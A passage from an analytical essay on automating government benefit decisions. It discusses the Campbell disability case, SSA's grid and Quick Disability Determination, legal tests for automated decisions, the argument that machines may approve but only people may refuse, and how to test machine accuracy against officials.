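The appeals court had also worried that Campbell had no real chance to dispute what the agency claimed about jobs. The justices replied that a claimant needs that chance when an agency announces a fact at a hearing, but not when the agency has already tested the fact fairly in making a regulation.

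The grid handles a difficult question. Someone had to estimate how many light, unskilled jobs there were for people in their early fifties with little schooling, and decide how many were enough. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, suggests that disability decisions as a whole express a value judgement about which people count as the deserving poor. SSA made its judgement about jobs once, for everybody, so that officials would only have to look up the result. A careful defender of this view would therefore accept that rules involve judgement, but argue that people have already exercised it and that doing so again in every case causes delay and inconsistency.

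### Why divide the work this way?

The argument for giving rules to machines is mainly about consistency. According to Bell, the critical internal challenge of any bureaucracy is keeping front-line staff consistent with its policy and with one another. Agencies train and retrain staff and review their decisions, but reviewers duplicate work and need coordinating themselves, and some staff resist the policy. A program that applies a written rule gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an official can explain the result by citing the rule. The agency can use the time it saves on claims that need a person.

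Bell argues that agencies need to allow their staff some discretion because the people who draft rules can't foresee every circumstance and some relevant factors can't be expressed as numbers. He also doubts that machine learning is suited to resolving conflicting witness accounts of past events, since it is unclear what the input data would be.

Another difficulty is that what is true of a group may not be true of an individual in it. Bell gives the example of lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Studies may show that a chemical causes a disease in general, which helps estimate the risk to a population, but a court has to decide whether it caused this plaintiff's illness. Similarly, even if a model correctly shows that most 52-year-old maids with back trouble can lift 20 pounds, Campbell might be unable to. An official also reasons from general experience, so the difference is partly one of degree.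 But the official can ask Campbell how she does her shopping, as one of the justices thought the judge should have done.

Finally, the law sometimes requires a person to exercise judgement. If a legislature gives discretion to an official, she has to use it, just as she has to follow a fixed rule where the legislature has written one.

### Two legal tests

The most explicit American test for automating a decision is in the U.S. Department of Labor's handbook, revised in March 2012. Reviewers use it to score states' "nonmonetary" unemployment decisions, which concern matters other than past earnings, such as why a claimant left her job. Guidance on scoring fully automated decisions goes back at least to the previous edition, *UI Performs* (2005).

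According to the 2012 handbook, some states let a program decide limited issues, often whether the claimant was available for work or looking for it, using only her answers. The department allows this if the facts "lead to only one conclusion". The program must also collect all the relevant facts, confirm her answer and let her change it, and warn her that the answer raises an issue that will affect her benefits. The state can't make her interpret its eligibility rules.

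A state might require two job applications a week, and a claimant might report none. If she offers no excuse and the state's law allows none, only one conclusion is possible. If she says that she had the flu, or that her old employer has promised to take her back next month, somebody has to decide whether that excuses her. Under the test, such a mixed case goes to an adjudicator, who decides the whole issue.

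The phrase "only one conclusion" can be read in two ways. Ho and colleagues think the department modelled it on federal contracting policy, where the test is whether the government has discretion to choose between two or more courses of action. If the handbook uses the same test, a program could decide any question that has one right answer in law, however hard that answer is to find, such as whether Campbell could lift 20 pounds. But the handbook requires the *facts* to lead to one conclusion, which suggests a stricter test: the program must stop whenever the evidence could reasonably support two answers. Only the stricter reading would have helped Campbell, and it also fits better with the department's demand for complete facts.

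Even on the stricter reading, someone has to decide which cases qualify, and Ho and colleagues expect that line to be very difficult to police. If the program sorts the cases itself, it already makes some of the judgements that the test reserves for people. The U.S. Department of Labor concedes that nonmonetary decisions involve "an inherent degree of subjectivity". Before failing a decision for poor quality, it requires two reviewers to assess the case independently, and a third if they disagree. Before automating anything, a state could similarly give several adjudicators the same set of answers and automate only the patterns on which they all agree.

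The department can enforce the test only weakly, because the handbook is a scoring guide. A decision needs at least 95 points out of 100 to pass, and 75% of the decisions reviewed must pass. A state that issued at least 100,000 of these decisions in the previous year has to sample only 100 each quarter, which is at most 0.4% of a year's decisions at that volume. Reviewers can't rate a claimant's information as adequate if the file lacks proof that the program confirmed her answer and warned her. But on the 2005 edition's scale, a decision loses only five points for inadequate claimant information, so it would still pass if it had no other fault.

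In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council concluded that "expert systems" could assist an official with a discretionary decision but should not make the decision or "fetter" her discretion, which means to restrict it in advance. Writing as the ombudsman for New South Wales, who investigates complaints about the state's agencies, Miller explains the legal reasoning in *A New 'Machinery of Government'?*. When a parliament grants discretion, it accepts that it can't fix the right outcomes beforehand. It also forbids the official to fix them with rigid rules of her own, so she must stay open to exceptional cases. A program that prevents this produces unlawful decisions, even if most of its results are sensible.

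In a mixed case, Australian law lets other people perform parts of an official's task on her behalf if she couldn't practically do everything herself. Lawyers call this the *Carltona* principle. Miller thinks it might extend to some software, though an agency couldn't rely on it merely because the software was more efficient. The official must still make a real contribution herself. In some immigration cases, the Federal Court overturned decisions because the decision-maker hadn't had time to read the material.

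The Australian position is less restrictive where there is no discretion, but an agency may still lack the authority to automate a decision. Statutes give powers to legal persons, and a program is not a legal person. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman has therefore advised that an agency's authority to automate decisions is beyond doubt only if legislation specifically provides for it.

Neither test governs American disability claims, but Campbell's case shows how they differ. The Labor Department's test, read strictly, would send the question of her capacity to an adjudicator because the doctors disagreed. The Australian rule about discretion would not, because the judge had no choice between two lawful answers. Campbell would have to rely on other parts of Australian administrative law, such as the requirement to analyse the relevant material properly. "Judgement" is the better criterion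 for protecting claimants because many of the hardest questions in benefits cases are disputed questions of fact.

### Turning standards into rules

An agency can replace an open-ended standard with a rule, as SSA did with the grid, and wanting to automate gives it another reason to do so. Opponents worry that each such change looks harmless while officials gradually stop paying attention to individual circumstances.

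Every rule covers some cases it shouldn't or misses some it should. Bell gives the example of a 1960 regulation that barred pilots from flying for airlines once they turned 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Many pilots over 60 had a much lower risk than many younger ones, and decisions based on medical records would have distinguished high-risk pilots from low-risk ones more accurately. Simpler rules generally produce more of these errors, and an agency that chooses rules because they are easy to code will tend to choose simple ones.

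Campbell's later history shows what this can mean for a claimant. She applied again, and SSA found her disabled from January 1981. The second judge seems to have had much the same evidence as the first, but he also noted that she had marked difficulty sitting, standing and walking. He described her as a "sad individual", which none of the grid's four inputs would record, and found that emotional problems complicated her back disorder.

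The regulations did allow for claimants like her. Under them, the grid described only "major functional and vocational patterns", and judges were to apply a row only if it described the claimant accurately and not to apply the age brackets "mechanically in a borderline situation". These exceptions were part of the reason the U.S. Supreme Court found the grid fair. But an exception is useful only if somebody notices that it applies. Justice Marshall, who dissented in part, pointed out that nobody had told Campbell that her claim depended on light work or explained what the term meant, so she could hardly have known which facts to volunteer.

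Justice Brennan blamed the judge, who had a duty to look for relevant facts. He was probably right not to blame the grid, since nothing in it stopped the judge from asking Campbell about lifting or her state of mind. This defence of the grid is less convincing for a program, which collects only the information its designers thought to include. A program would have treated Campbell as an ordinary Rule 202.10 claimant because nothing in its inputs marked her as unusual. An agency that wants to automate the grid therefore needs an official to talk to the claimant before the program runs, not only when it flags a problem.

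Defenders of rules reply that officials who apply a flexible standard may not give people careful individual attention either. Before the grid, vocational experts treated similar claimants differently. With a published rule, claimants know what they have to prove, and supervisors can more easily see when an official has departed from policy. Because the rule is definite, opponents can also challenge it much more easily than the private habits of hundreds of examiners. By the time of Campbell's case, one federal appeals court had found the grid's treatment of age arbitrary, an issue the Supreme Court left open.

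Much depends, though, on who writes the rule and how. Bell distinguishes legislative rules, which an agency usually makes after publishing a proposal and considering comments, from guidance, which lacks the force of law. In his example, the Federal Trade Commission declares it deceptive for a petrol station not to post octane ratings. If the declaration is only guidance, the agency must prove in each case that the missing ratings deceived customers, whereas under a legislative rule it need only prove that they were missing. The grid was a legislative rule, and Congress had given SSA unusually broad authority to write such standards.

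A threshold that a contractor picks while programming has no such authority. Suppose the statute requires claimants to be "available for work" and the contractor codes this as "available at least four days a week". The agency has made a new rule without inviting comments, and claimants may never learn that it exists. The argument that published rules prevent arbitrary treatment doesn't apply here. In Australia, even a published policy wouldn't be enough where the statute grants discretion, because the official would still have to consider departing from it.

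Some of the crudeness of rules might be avoidable. Bell expects that a rule that could take almost innumerable factors into account would produce fewer wrong decisions. Machine learning makes such rules possible, but it relies on correlations that may make no sense to anyone. Bell imagines a model that predicts a shopper's taste in shoes from the fruit she buys for breakfast. Courts expect some sensible connection between the trait a regulation singles out and the problem it addresses, and Bell doubts that an agency could use an unintuitive correlation even as guidance for deciding cases. A claimant also can't contest a rule that nobody can state. Anyone who defends automation because published rules curb arbitrary treatment should therefore limit full automation to rules that people have written and can read, and let officials use machine-learning models only as advice.

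## The view that machines may approve but only people may refuse

Limiting full automation to rules that people can read would exclude most machine-learning models, however reliable they are. Yet some claims are so strong that a model can identify them from the application alone, even if nobody could write down the rule it uses. An agency could instead let a program approve these claims and pass all others to officials, who would be the only ones able to refuse a claim.

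Some unemployment agencies do nearly the reverse. Under the Labor Department's "only one conclusion" test, if a claimant reports no job applications, a program may decide against her without any official reading her answers.

### Why a refusal is different

If SSA wrongly refuses the warehouse worker, he may have no income during the months he spends appealing. If SSA wrongly pays someone else, the loss is spread across so many taxpayers that each will barely notice it. Wrongful refusals are also harder to correct than wrongful awards, which the agency can recheck whenever it likes. The worker has to realise that the agency made a mistake, meet a deadline and argue his case while in pain, and if he gives up, nobody may ever discover the error.

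The law also imposes fewer requirements on an agency when it approves a claim than when it denies one. Due process protects people from the government, so a claimant who receives everything he asked for rarely needs a hearing. Engstrom and colleagues note that officials who deny benefits must generally explain why, which is difficult if they relied on a model that nobody can fully explain. Few people demand an explanation for an award, but some do contest one, and SSA lets a claimant ask for reconsideration even when it has allowed the claim in full.

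This reasoning works best when the decision affects only the applicant and the treasury. If a patent office wrongly grants the engineer a patent on her hinge, she can stop other people from making something they had every right to make. Even in benefits, a wrongful grant can hurt the person who receives it, because the agency may demand the money back after they have spent it. A defender of this view should therefore require an official to decide whether to reclaim money as well as whether to refuse a claim. Otherwise an agency could let a machine approve a claim and then reverse the approval a year later.

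### How Quick Disability Determination works

SSA has used a cautious version of this approach since 2006, when it began testing Quick Disability Determination (QDD) in the Boston region. QDD is the fast track for new claims that screened them partly by the date the disability began. It went nationwide in February 2008. A claim passes through it as follows:

1. A local SSA office transfers the claimant's electronic file to the state's Disability Determination Service. Software scores the claim during the transfer, as the Social Security Administration (2024) explains in its instructions to staff.
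2. The model looks for claims that are very likely to succeed and for which the state office can easily get the medical evidence. According to the AI inventory of the Social Security Administration (2024), the scores draw on application forms that millions of earlier claimants filled in.
3. If the model selects the claim, an alert appears on the local office's screen. Within one working day of receiving the file, the state office assigns it to an examiner with experience of priority cases.
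4. The examiner applies the same legal standards as in any other claim. She may still find that the claimant isn't disabled.

The software therefore never awards anything. It decides who gets an early answer, and a person decides what the answer is.

*Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) reports that the model flagged 148,102 cases in fiscal 2020, or 7.1% of the total. The median flagged case took 13 days, compared with 100 days for the rest. About a quarter of the flagged cases still took more than a month.

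The best direct evidence of accuracy is a 2009 audit by SSA's Office of the Inspector General, *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations*, which found that SSA had allowed 537 of 575 sampled flagged cases, about 93%. At the time, the agency aimed to flag 3.8% of cases, but it raised that target in stages to 6.5% by fiscal 2015. Flagging more claims usually brings in some weaker ones, so the allowance rate may have fallen since. The examiners also knew that these were QDD cases, which may have made them more willing to allow them.

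Death records can be used to check the model's selections without relying on examiners' opinions. Among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually won, Koudou and Dely found that 32.1% of those in the fast track died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. The model was finding gravely ill people. For many of them, an award that took a hundred days would have come too late to help much.

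### When examiners could award but not refuse

A state examiner and a medical or psychological consultant normally decide a disability claim together. SSA relaxed this requirement for fast-track claims in a rule in the Federal Register (2010). From November 2010, an examiner could approve a QDD claim in full without the consultant, but generally still needed the consultant to refuse one. The rule also covered "compassionate allowances", a separate fast track for diseases that invariably qualify. It excluded children claiming Supplemental Security Income, the benefit for people with low incomes.

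SSA wanted to free its consultants for harder cases. It was already testing a broader arrangement in 20 state agencies, where examiners could both award and refuse some claims alone. In its quality reviews, these states were at least about as accurate as the others. Its actuaries expected the 2010 rule to add only about $10 million to benefit payments over ten years if the share of fast-track claims stayed the same, or $23 million if it grew to 6%.

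A former medical consultant objected that the rule was "unbalanced". He thought it implied that examiners were better at awarding claims than at refusing them, and that claimants deserved a doctor's opinion only before a refusal. SSA answered that it wanted to pay people quickly, that examiners were competent to make these awards, and that the rule covered only some of the most obvious ones. A better answer would have been that the rule makes sense even if examiners are equally good at awarding and refusing claims, because a mistaken refusal that no doctor has checked does more harm than a mistaken award.

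Another commenter asked SSA to let examiners make partial awards too, for example by finding someone disabled from a later date than he claimed. SSA declined for the same reasons it had excluded refusals. Anyone designing an automatic approval system would have to draw the same distinction between full and partial awards, since a partial award also refuses part of the claim.

In 2015 Congress required SSA to make every reasonable effort to have a qualified physician, psychiatrist or psychologist review each disability claim before deciding it. Congressional Research Service's *Social Security and Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) Provisions* (2015) explains that this requirement covered all determinations, so awards no longer received lighter review than denials, and the 20-state test ended too. SSA phased out the examiners' power to award QDD claims alone, and it expired in December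 2018.

In other respects, American disability law has stronger safeguards against wrongful awards than against wrongful refusals. By statute, SSA must review at least half of the state offices' allowances. At the hearing level, it required staff to run the Insight tool on fully favourable drafts but not on unfavourable ones. More recently, the Social Security Administration (2025) described to a conference of claimants' representatives a "Targeted Denial Review", in which a predictive model selects the refusals most likely to be wrong for staff to re-examine. The agency said this addressed the concern that it cared only about incorrect allowances. The review fits well with the view that only people may refuse, because the model can send a refusal back to staff but can't issue one.

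### Moving likely winners up the hearing queue

SSA used a model to order its hearing queue by looking for people who had lost at reconsideration but were likely to win at a hearing. Specialised teams looked at the cases the model picked, but judges never saw its estimates. SSA also used the model to look for claims it had dismissed on procedural grounds but would otherwise have paid.

Officials told Engstrom and colleagues that the usual rate of full awards was 2.5–3%, while the model flagged 10% of cases. The usual rate is puzzling because some judges granted benefits in more than 90% of their cases, so it probably counts only awards that SSA made before a hearing. If both percentages cover the same group of claims, then for every 1,000 claims, the model flagged 100 and SSA awarded benefits in 25 to 30. Even if all those awards were among the flagged claims, at least 70 of the 100 flags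 were wrong.

Naïve Bayes tends to produce overconfident estimates because it ignores the link between age and impairment, so it may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of an award are even, and that a bad back and an age over 50 each double them. The model multiplies the two effects and gets odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. But if age adds nothing once we know about the bad back, the true odds are two to one, or 67%.

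Overstating claimants' chances matters much less when a model orders a queue than when it decides claims automatically, because the model can still put stronger claims ahead of weaker ones. When it gets the order wrong, someone has an early hearing and loses. If SSA had paid the flagged claims automatically, more than two-thirds of those grants might have been wrongful.

### When automatic approval would pay

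How sure would a model have to be? Take some invented figures. A review costs 500 and the reviewer is always right. A wrongful grant costs 20,000 and a wrongful denial 100,000, counting the harm to the claimant. If *p* is the chance that the claimant is entitled to the benefit, the agency can choose the cheapest of three options:

| Option | Average cost | Cheaper than review when |
|---|---|---|
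| Send the claim to a reviewer | 500 | – |
| Approve automatically | (1 − *p*) × 20,000 | *p* is above 97.5% |
| Refuse automatically | *p* × 100,000 | *p* is below 0.5% |

If a model is 98% sure that a claimant is entitled, approving the claim costs 400 on average, which is less than the 500 that a review costs. If it is 98% sure that the claimant isn't entitled, refusing the claim costs 2,000 on average, four times as much as a review. The model should therefore act alone only in the first case, even though it is equally confident in both.

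By these figures, SSA should not have paid every QDD claim automatically. About 7% of the claims in the 2009 audit failed, so automatic approval would have cost about 1,300 a claim. It would have made sense only for the claims with the highest scores, and only if the model could reliably separate them from the rest. A disability award can also last for years. If a wrongful award cost 100,000, the same as a wrongful refusal, a claim would need a 99.5% chance of being valid before the model should approve it.

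Assuming a perfect reviewer makes a large difference to these results. If reviewers instead wrongly refuse 5% of the people who are entitled and wrongly approve 5% of those who aren't, then with the original costs, automatic approval is the better choice whenever *p* is above about 77%, while automatic refusal still requires *p* to be below about 1.6%. Automatic approval removes the risk that a reviewer will wrongly refuse someone who is entitled. However, reviewers probably make far fewer mistakes on claims as clear as most QDD cases, so 77% is too low a threshold for those.

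The calculation doesn't support a complete ban on automatic refusals. A claimant who reports earnings of ten times the limit fails at step one, and a program can be nearly certain of it. Defenders who want a person to decide even this case need more than the argument about costs. They could say that the claimant may have typed an extra zero, which an official would discover by phoning him. It is also harder to prove that a program refuses safely than that it approves safely. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 200 of the people it refuses are entitled, an agency would have to check about 600 of them at random and find no mistakes. For approvals at the 97.5% threshold, about 120 checks would be enough.

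### The people left in the slow queue

Letting some claimants go first makes others wait longer, but for QDD this effect seems to have been small. In fiscal 2020, flagged cases took 27 days on average and the rest took 113, for an overall average of about 107. If the fast track had only changed the order of the queue, it would have added about six days to each ordinary claimant's wait and taken about 80 days off each flagged claimant's.

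Waiting times have since risen far more than that for other reasons. The average wait for a first decision rose from 110 days in 2017 to 231 in August 2024, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025). State offices were losing examiners during much of this period, and output per year of staff time fell by 21% between fiscal 2019 and 2023, according to NOSSCR's *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025). The backlog has shrunk from 1.27 million claims in June 2024 to 830,000 by March 2026, based on agency figures in the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026).

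A more troubling problem is that QDD favours claimants whose medical evidence is easy to obtain. The National Academy of Social Insurance points out that some people apply with very little evidence because they have no insurance, are homeless or live far from a clinic. They may be just as ill as the people in the fast track. The death figures also suggest that the model misses many urgent cases. If SSA eventually allowed 30% of the 2.08 million adult cases that the model didn't flag in fiscal 2015, about 28,000 of those claimants died within a year of applying, compared with at most about 40,000 fast-track claimants. Defenders can fairly reply that ending QDD would help none of the 28,000, but the agency should look for such claimants by other means.

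Examiners might also come to distrust any claim that the machine didn't favour. That distrust would be more reasonable the more claims the machine removed from the pile. Suppose that 40% of claims deserve to succeed, and that a program removes the best 7%, of which 93% deserve to. Among the claims that remain, 36% are good, so an examiner has little reason to change her attitude. But if the program grew to remove 35% of claims with the same accuracy, only about 11% of the remainder would be good. An examiner who refused nearly everyone would usually be right, and she could easily stop reading carefully. Hiding the scores, as SSA did with its judges, wouldn't help much then, because she would know what kind of claims reached her. The agency could mix in some strong claims at random, although those claimants would wait longer for their money.

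### Unpublished criteria and fraud

A sorting model can also act as an unpublished rule. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2023) describes an audit that looked for claims with similar scores that QDD might or might not have selected, depending on which state office handled them. Two equally ill people could apparently have been treated differently because they lived in different states. The definition of disability doesn't explain such a difference, and neither claimant would have known about it.

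Defenders can reply that sorting takes away nobody's right to a benefit, so it needs less public scrutiny than a rule for refusing people. But delay can still harm someone with a few months to live. Compassionate allowances show that SSA can be more open. The agency published its list of 50 qualifying conditions in 2008, added 38 more in 2010, and invited the public to suggest others. A claimant or his doctor can check whether his disease is on the list.

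Publishing the criteria may make fraud easier, and so may automatic approval itself. The QDD model learned from forms that people filled in when an examiner was going to check their evidence. If certain answers led straight to payment, some applicants would learn to give them, and the model's past accuracy would no longer be a good guide to its future accuracy. In the worked example, if a program approves 1,000 claims and 20 are wrongful grants, only six more false claims would push the error rate above 2.5%, the point beyond which reviewing every claim is cheaper.

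An examiner who reads the file may also miss fraud, because the medical evidence itself may be false. The 2015 act barred SSA, except for good cause, from considering evidence from doctors who had certain fraud convictions or were excluded from federal health programs. It also directed the agency to extend its joint investigation units, which look for disability fraud before payments begin, to every state. An agency could use such investigations and random checks alongside automatic approval, and limit automatic approval to claims whose decisive facts it had confirmed with a hospital or laboratory. If the existing duty to review half of all allowances applied to automatic awards, it would catch some false claims too, but the reviews would use up much of the money the agency had hoped to save.

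## The view that the more accurate decision-maker should decide

How much an agency should let a program approve depends heavily on how accurate the program is compared with officials. Some writers think every task should go to whichever of the two does it more accurately, with no tasks reserved for people in advance.

### Comparing machines with existing officials

Coglianese, who largely agrees with Huq about the right to a human decision, is a leading defender of this view. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai 2022) begins with human error. Officials get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Disability claimants get markedly different results depending on which official handles the claim. Having officials decide in groups doesn't reliably help, because groups tend to exaggerate any bias their members share. Since agencies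 already tolerate these failings, Coglianese and Lai argue that a machine should be judged by whether it does better than the officials who do the job now, and not rejected merely because it is imperfect.

They read American law as having no rule that reserves decisions for people in principle. They think a machine would pass the *Mathews* test quite easily if it made fewer errors and ran more efficiently, and that due process might eventually require agencies to use one. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) compares an algorithm to a thermometer to explain how an agency could meet its duty to give reasons. An official who penalises a food company for keeping perishable food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but she doesn't have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could state its algorithm's objective, describe the data, and show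 that the results meet the objective at least as well as the current process does.

The analogy holds only if the agency can check its algorithm as easily as the official can check her thermometer by putting it in ice water. No comparable test exists for disability. Comparing a machine's decisions with those of officials shows how often they agree, but not which is right when they differ.

The same difficulty weakens some of the evidence that machines do better. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that one algorithm could cut jailing at bail hearings by up to 42% with no change in crime, and another could help regulators find up to 600% more water polluters. Both figures are projections, and both concern facts that someone can later observe, such as whether a released defendant commits a crime, whereas a benefits agency seldom finds out whether a person it refused was entitled to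 benefits.

Coglianese and Lai recommend automation only where an agency has the money and expertise to run the system, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, plenty of data on similar cases, and data that still reflect the people now applying. The need for a precise goal is especially demanding, because "fairness" has to become a formula and somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. Coglianese sees this as an advantage, since automation could push legislatures to say more clearly what they want.

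### Testing as a requirement of due process

Coglianese and Lai advise agencies to make the comparison, and Ho and colleagues argue that the Constitution already requires it. An agency that has never measured its mistakes doesn't know the risk of error or the value of additional safeguards, so nobody can apply the *Mathews* balancing test. Appeals don't make up for this, because a court considers one claimant at a time while a small change to a program can affect thousands. Ho and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 1974 that managing quality across the whole caseload is a form of due process.

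The federal case over Michigan's fraud-detection system depended largely on the wording of notices, and the appeals court held that the supervisors were immune because they hadn't violated clearly established law. The court said little about how the state should have designed or tested the system. Missouri's food-benefits agency, by contrast, hadn't modernised at all, and it was so short of staff that people lost benefits because they couldn't get through for an interview. A federal judge ordered the agency to measure and report its average call waits and the share of denials that resulted from missed interviews. The Missouri case shows that testing is still necessary when people are in charge.

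Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law explicitly requires testing AI against a human baseline. Their constitutional argument is therefore about what courts should hold. They also want Congress to legislate and pay for the testing.

If agencies had to test only machines, they could avoid this duty by keeping officials whose accuracy nobody has measured. Ho and colleagues answer that the amount of testing should depend on the stakes, that small pilots with a fallback should go ahead freely, and that an agency that has not measured its officials' accuracy could do so while it tries out the machine. Regularly testing every system that affects benefits would be fairer still, but they admit it would cost more.

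Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a matching role for judges, "deference to audit". Courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI for quality, fairness and accuracy, and defer to the agency if it had. One audit could cover many decisions, which would save work. But a claimant whom the machine wrongly refused would still need an appeal, as with Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision.

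### Designing the test

To find out whether a computer program could decide food-benefit applications, a state needs a random sample of cases and a trustworthy answer for each one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how SNAP already produces such answers. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors review each household's file again, re-interview the household, collect new information and work out what it should have received. In fiscal 2024, they counted a payment as an error if it differed from that amount by more than $56.

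This sample is useful, but it leaves out everyone the state refused, so measuring wrongful denials requires a separate sample. The omission could soon matter more because, from October 2027, a state must pay part of its SNAP benefit costs if its payment error rate (overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits) is 6% or higher. A program that refused every doubtful household could lower that rate while denying benefits to people who qualified.

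Once the state has the answers, it can have officials and the program decide the same cases separately. It should count wrongful denials and wrongful grants separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 7%, officials and the program must each decide roughly 2,200 cases.

It should then break the results down by group. Suppose the program wrongly denies 70 of 1,000 applicants, including 30 of the 100 who are homeless. The overall wrongful denial rate is 7%, but it is 30% for homeless applicants and about 4% for everyone else.

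Good results on old files don't guarantee good results in use. Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot with a small, representative group while the agency keeps measuring its human service. They want the most rigorous tests, including field experiments or randomised trials, for programs that decide claims by themselves. An agency also has to consider that a new tool may change who asks for help. If 15,000 people have questions each month but only 10,000 phone, a chatbot may attract the other 5,000 and leave the phone lines as busy as before. An agency that looked only at call numbers would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had failed.

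Testing must continue after the pilot, because laws, claimants and software all change. Caputo would require an agency to go through a new public process whenever an update to its model effectively amended the rule the model applies.

### Fewer errors but more wrongful denials

An invented example shows why one accuracy figure isn't enough. Of every 1,000 claims, 500 deserve to succeed. Officials and a machine each decide all 1,000. The agency also considers letting the machine approve claims while officials decide those the machine would refuse.

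| Who decides | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 50 (5%) | 70 (7%) | 120 (12%) |
| Machine | 70 (7%) | 20 (2%) | 90 (9%) |
| Machine approves, officials decide the rest | 7 (0.7%) | 87 (8.7%) | 94 (9.4%) |

The machine makes 30 fewer errors than the officials, but it wrongly denies 20 more people. The second *Mathews* factor is the risk of an "erroneous deprivation", so it includes those 20 people but not the 50 wrongful grants that the machine avoids. The money saved on wrongful grants counts only under the third factor, the government's interest. Coglianese and Lai paraphrase the second factor as the risk of "decision-making error", which hides the difference between wrongful denials and wrongful grants. On these figures, a machine could be more accurate overall and still do worse on the part of the test that protects claimants.

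An agency has to decide how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful grant. Here, officials do better than the machine if a wrongful denial is more than 2.5 times as bad (50 divided by 20). In the earlier example of automatic approval, a wrongful denial cost 100,000 and a wrongful grant cost 20,000, so the denial was five times as bad. With those figures, the officials' mistakes cost 6.4 million per 1,000 claims and the machine's cost 7.4 million. Adding 500 for each claim the officials review brings their total to 6.9 million, which is still less than the machine's.

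The combination in the last row makes slightly more errors overall than the machine alone, but it cuts wrongful denials from 70 to seven. An entitled person is refused only if both the machine and an official get her case wrong, and officials wrongly refuse one entitled claimant in ten.

That calculation assumes that the officials' mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. If both get the same difficult cases wrong, officials might refuse 50 of the 70, and the combination would wrongly deny as many people as officials do alone. Officials may also judge a claim differently once they know that a machine would have refused it. An agency can't learn any of this from separate error rates for people and machines, so it has to test the combination as well.

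Chohlas-Wood simulated combinations of this kind for food benefits. States can have an experienced worker check some cases before paying, and he compared several ways of choosing what to check. Under his main assumptions, using a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with a language model that flagged specific discrepancies. However, he assumed that the model would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be right. A state would still need to run a trial, and the result is a good reason to do so.

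### Chatbots and the tax helpline

Ho and colleagues show that a basic test can take little work, so even agencies that struggle to answer the phone could run one. They found chatbots on the websites of 25 states and asked each one three questions about unemployment insurance. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to have ready, and six on whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none. Georgia had said that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99% of the time, but the chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents.

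Five states appeared to use generative AI, and their chatbots did better. Ho and colleagues asked these chatbots eleven more questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's got ten right, while South Dakota's got three. The mistakes were mostly about dates and sums. Florida requires claimants to have earned at least 1.5 times as much in total as in their best quarter. Its chatbot gave this rule correctly but then answered that $7,000 wasn't enough for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, although the threshold was $4,500. A person who believed this might never have applied, and a customer-satisfaction survey would probably have missed the error.

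The audit tested advice rather than decisions, and it asked too few questions to rank the states reliably. Ho and colleagues also could not say whether the chatbots were worse than people, because there are no public figures on how accurately staff answer calls about unemployment or food benefits.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, does have figures on the accuracy of its telephone advice. It introduced the service in 1974, and in 1978 Congress's audit office reported that about 87% of answers were correct. In 1987, the auditors judged 38% of answers wrong or incomplete, but they had changed their questions and sampling methods, so the two figures may not be comparable. The IRS disputed the auditors' methods and in 1988 set up its own programme of test calls, which the auditors examined and found reliable. The agency now records calls and reviews a random sample.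 It reported that roughly nine in ten answers were accurate in 2023.

The IRS also tried to test people and software together. In 1989, it piloted an "expert system" that guided staff through the questions to ask a caller. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but the auditors pointed out that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to continue the funding until the IRS did more testing.

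The error rate had fallen to 9% by 2008, but callers were waiting longer and fewer of them got through, so accuracy wasn't the only thing that needed monitoring. Checking tax advice is easier than checking a disability decision, because the tester can choose a question whose answer she already knows.

### Past decisions as the standard of correctness

An agency that treats its past decisions as the correct answers when testing a machine would mark the machine right for repeating an official's mistake and wrong for avoiding it. Many agencies would still be tempted to do this, since they have millions of past decisions.

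Wisconsin's experience during the pandemic illustrates the danger. The state worked with Google to train a model that could either lift holds on unemployment claims, which granted the benefit, or leave them for staff. An official later said that the model had learned the eligibility rules from four million decided claims and "made no mistakes", but state auditors reported projected weekly error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8%. Those rates are hard to interpret because the agency calculated them by comparing the model's predictions with staff decisions, so an "error" could have been the model's or the staff member's. The agency also rejected the auditors' call for ongoing tests.

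Defenders of testing can reply that agencies should test against better answers. Agencies can investigate a sample of cases afresh, as SNAP auditors do, or derive the answers from the law. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues took the second approach with unemployment claims in *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026). They wrote test cases using Colorado's statutes and the state's guidance for adjudicators, so the correct answers didn't depend on officials' past decisions.

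This reply is convincing for disputes about earnings or missing documents, but less so for claims that need a lot of judgement. If several careful reviewers examine Carmen Campbell and still disagree about whether she can lift 20 pounds, the agency has no trusted answer to score anyone against. Supporters of automation can fairly say that this doesn't favour officials either, but the agency will need a reason other than accuracy for choosing who decides such a claim.

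### Unusual cases

A decision-maker with a good average can also do very badly on the hardest cases. Coglianese and Lai accept that machine learning is no use for a one-off question, such as whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a particular junction on a particular day. They add that people also judge less reliably in unfamiliar circumstances, so a machine only needs to cope better than people do.

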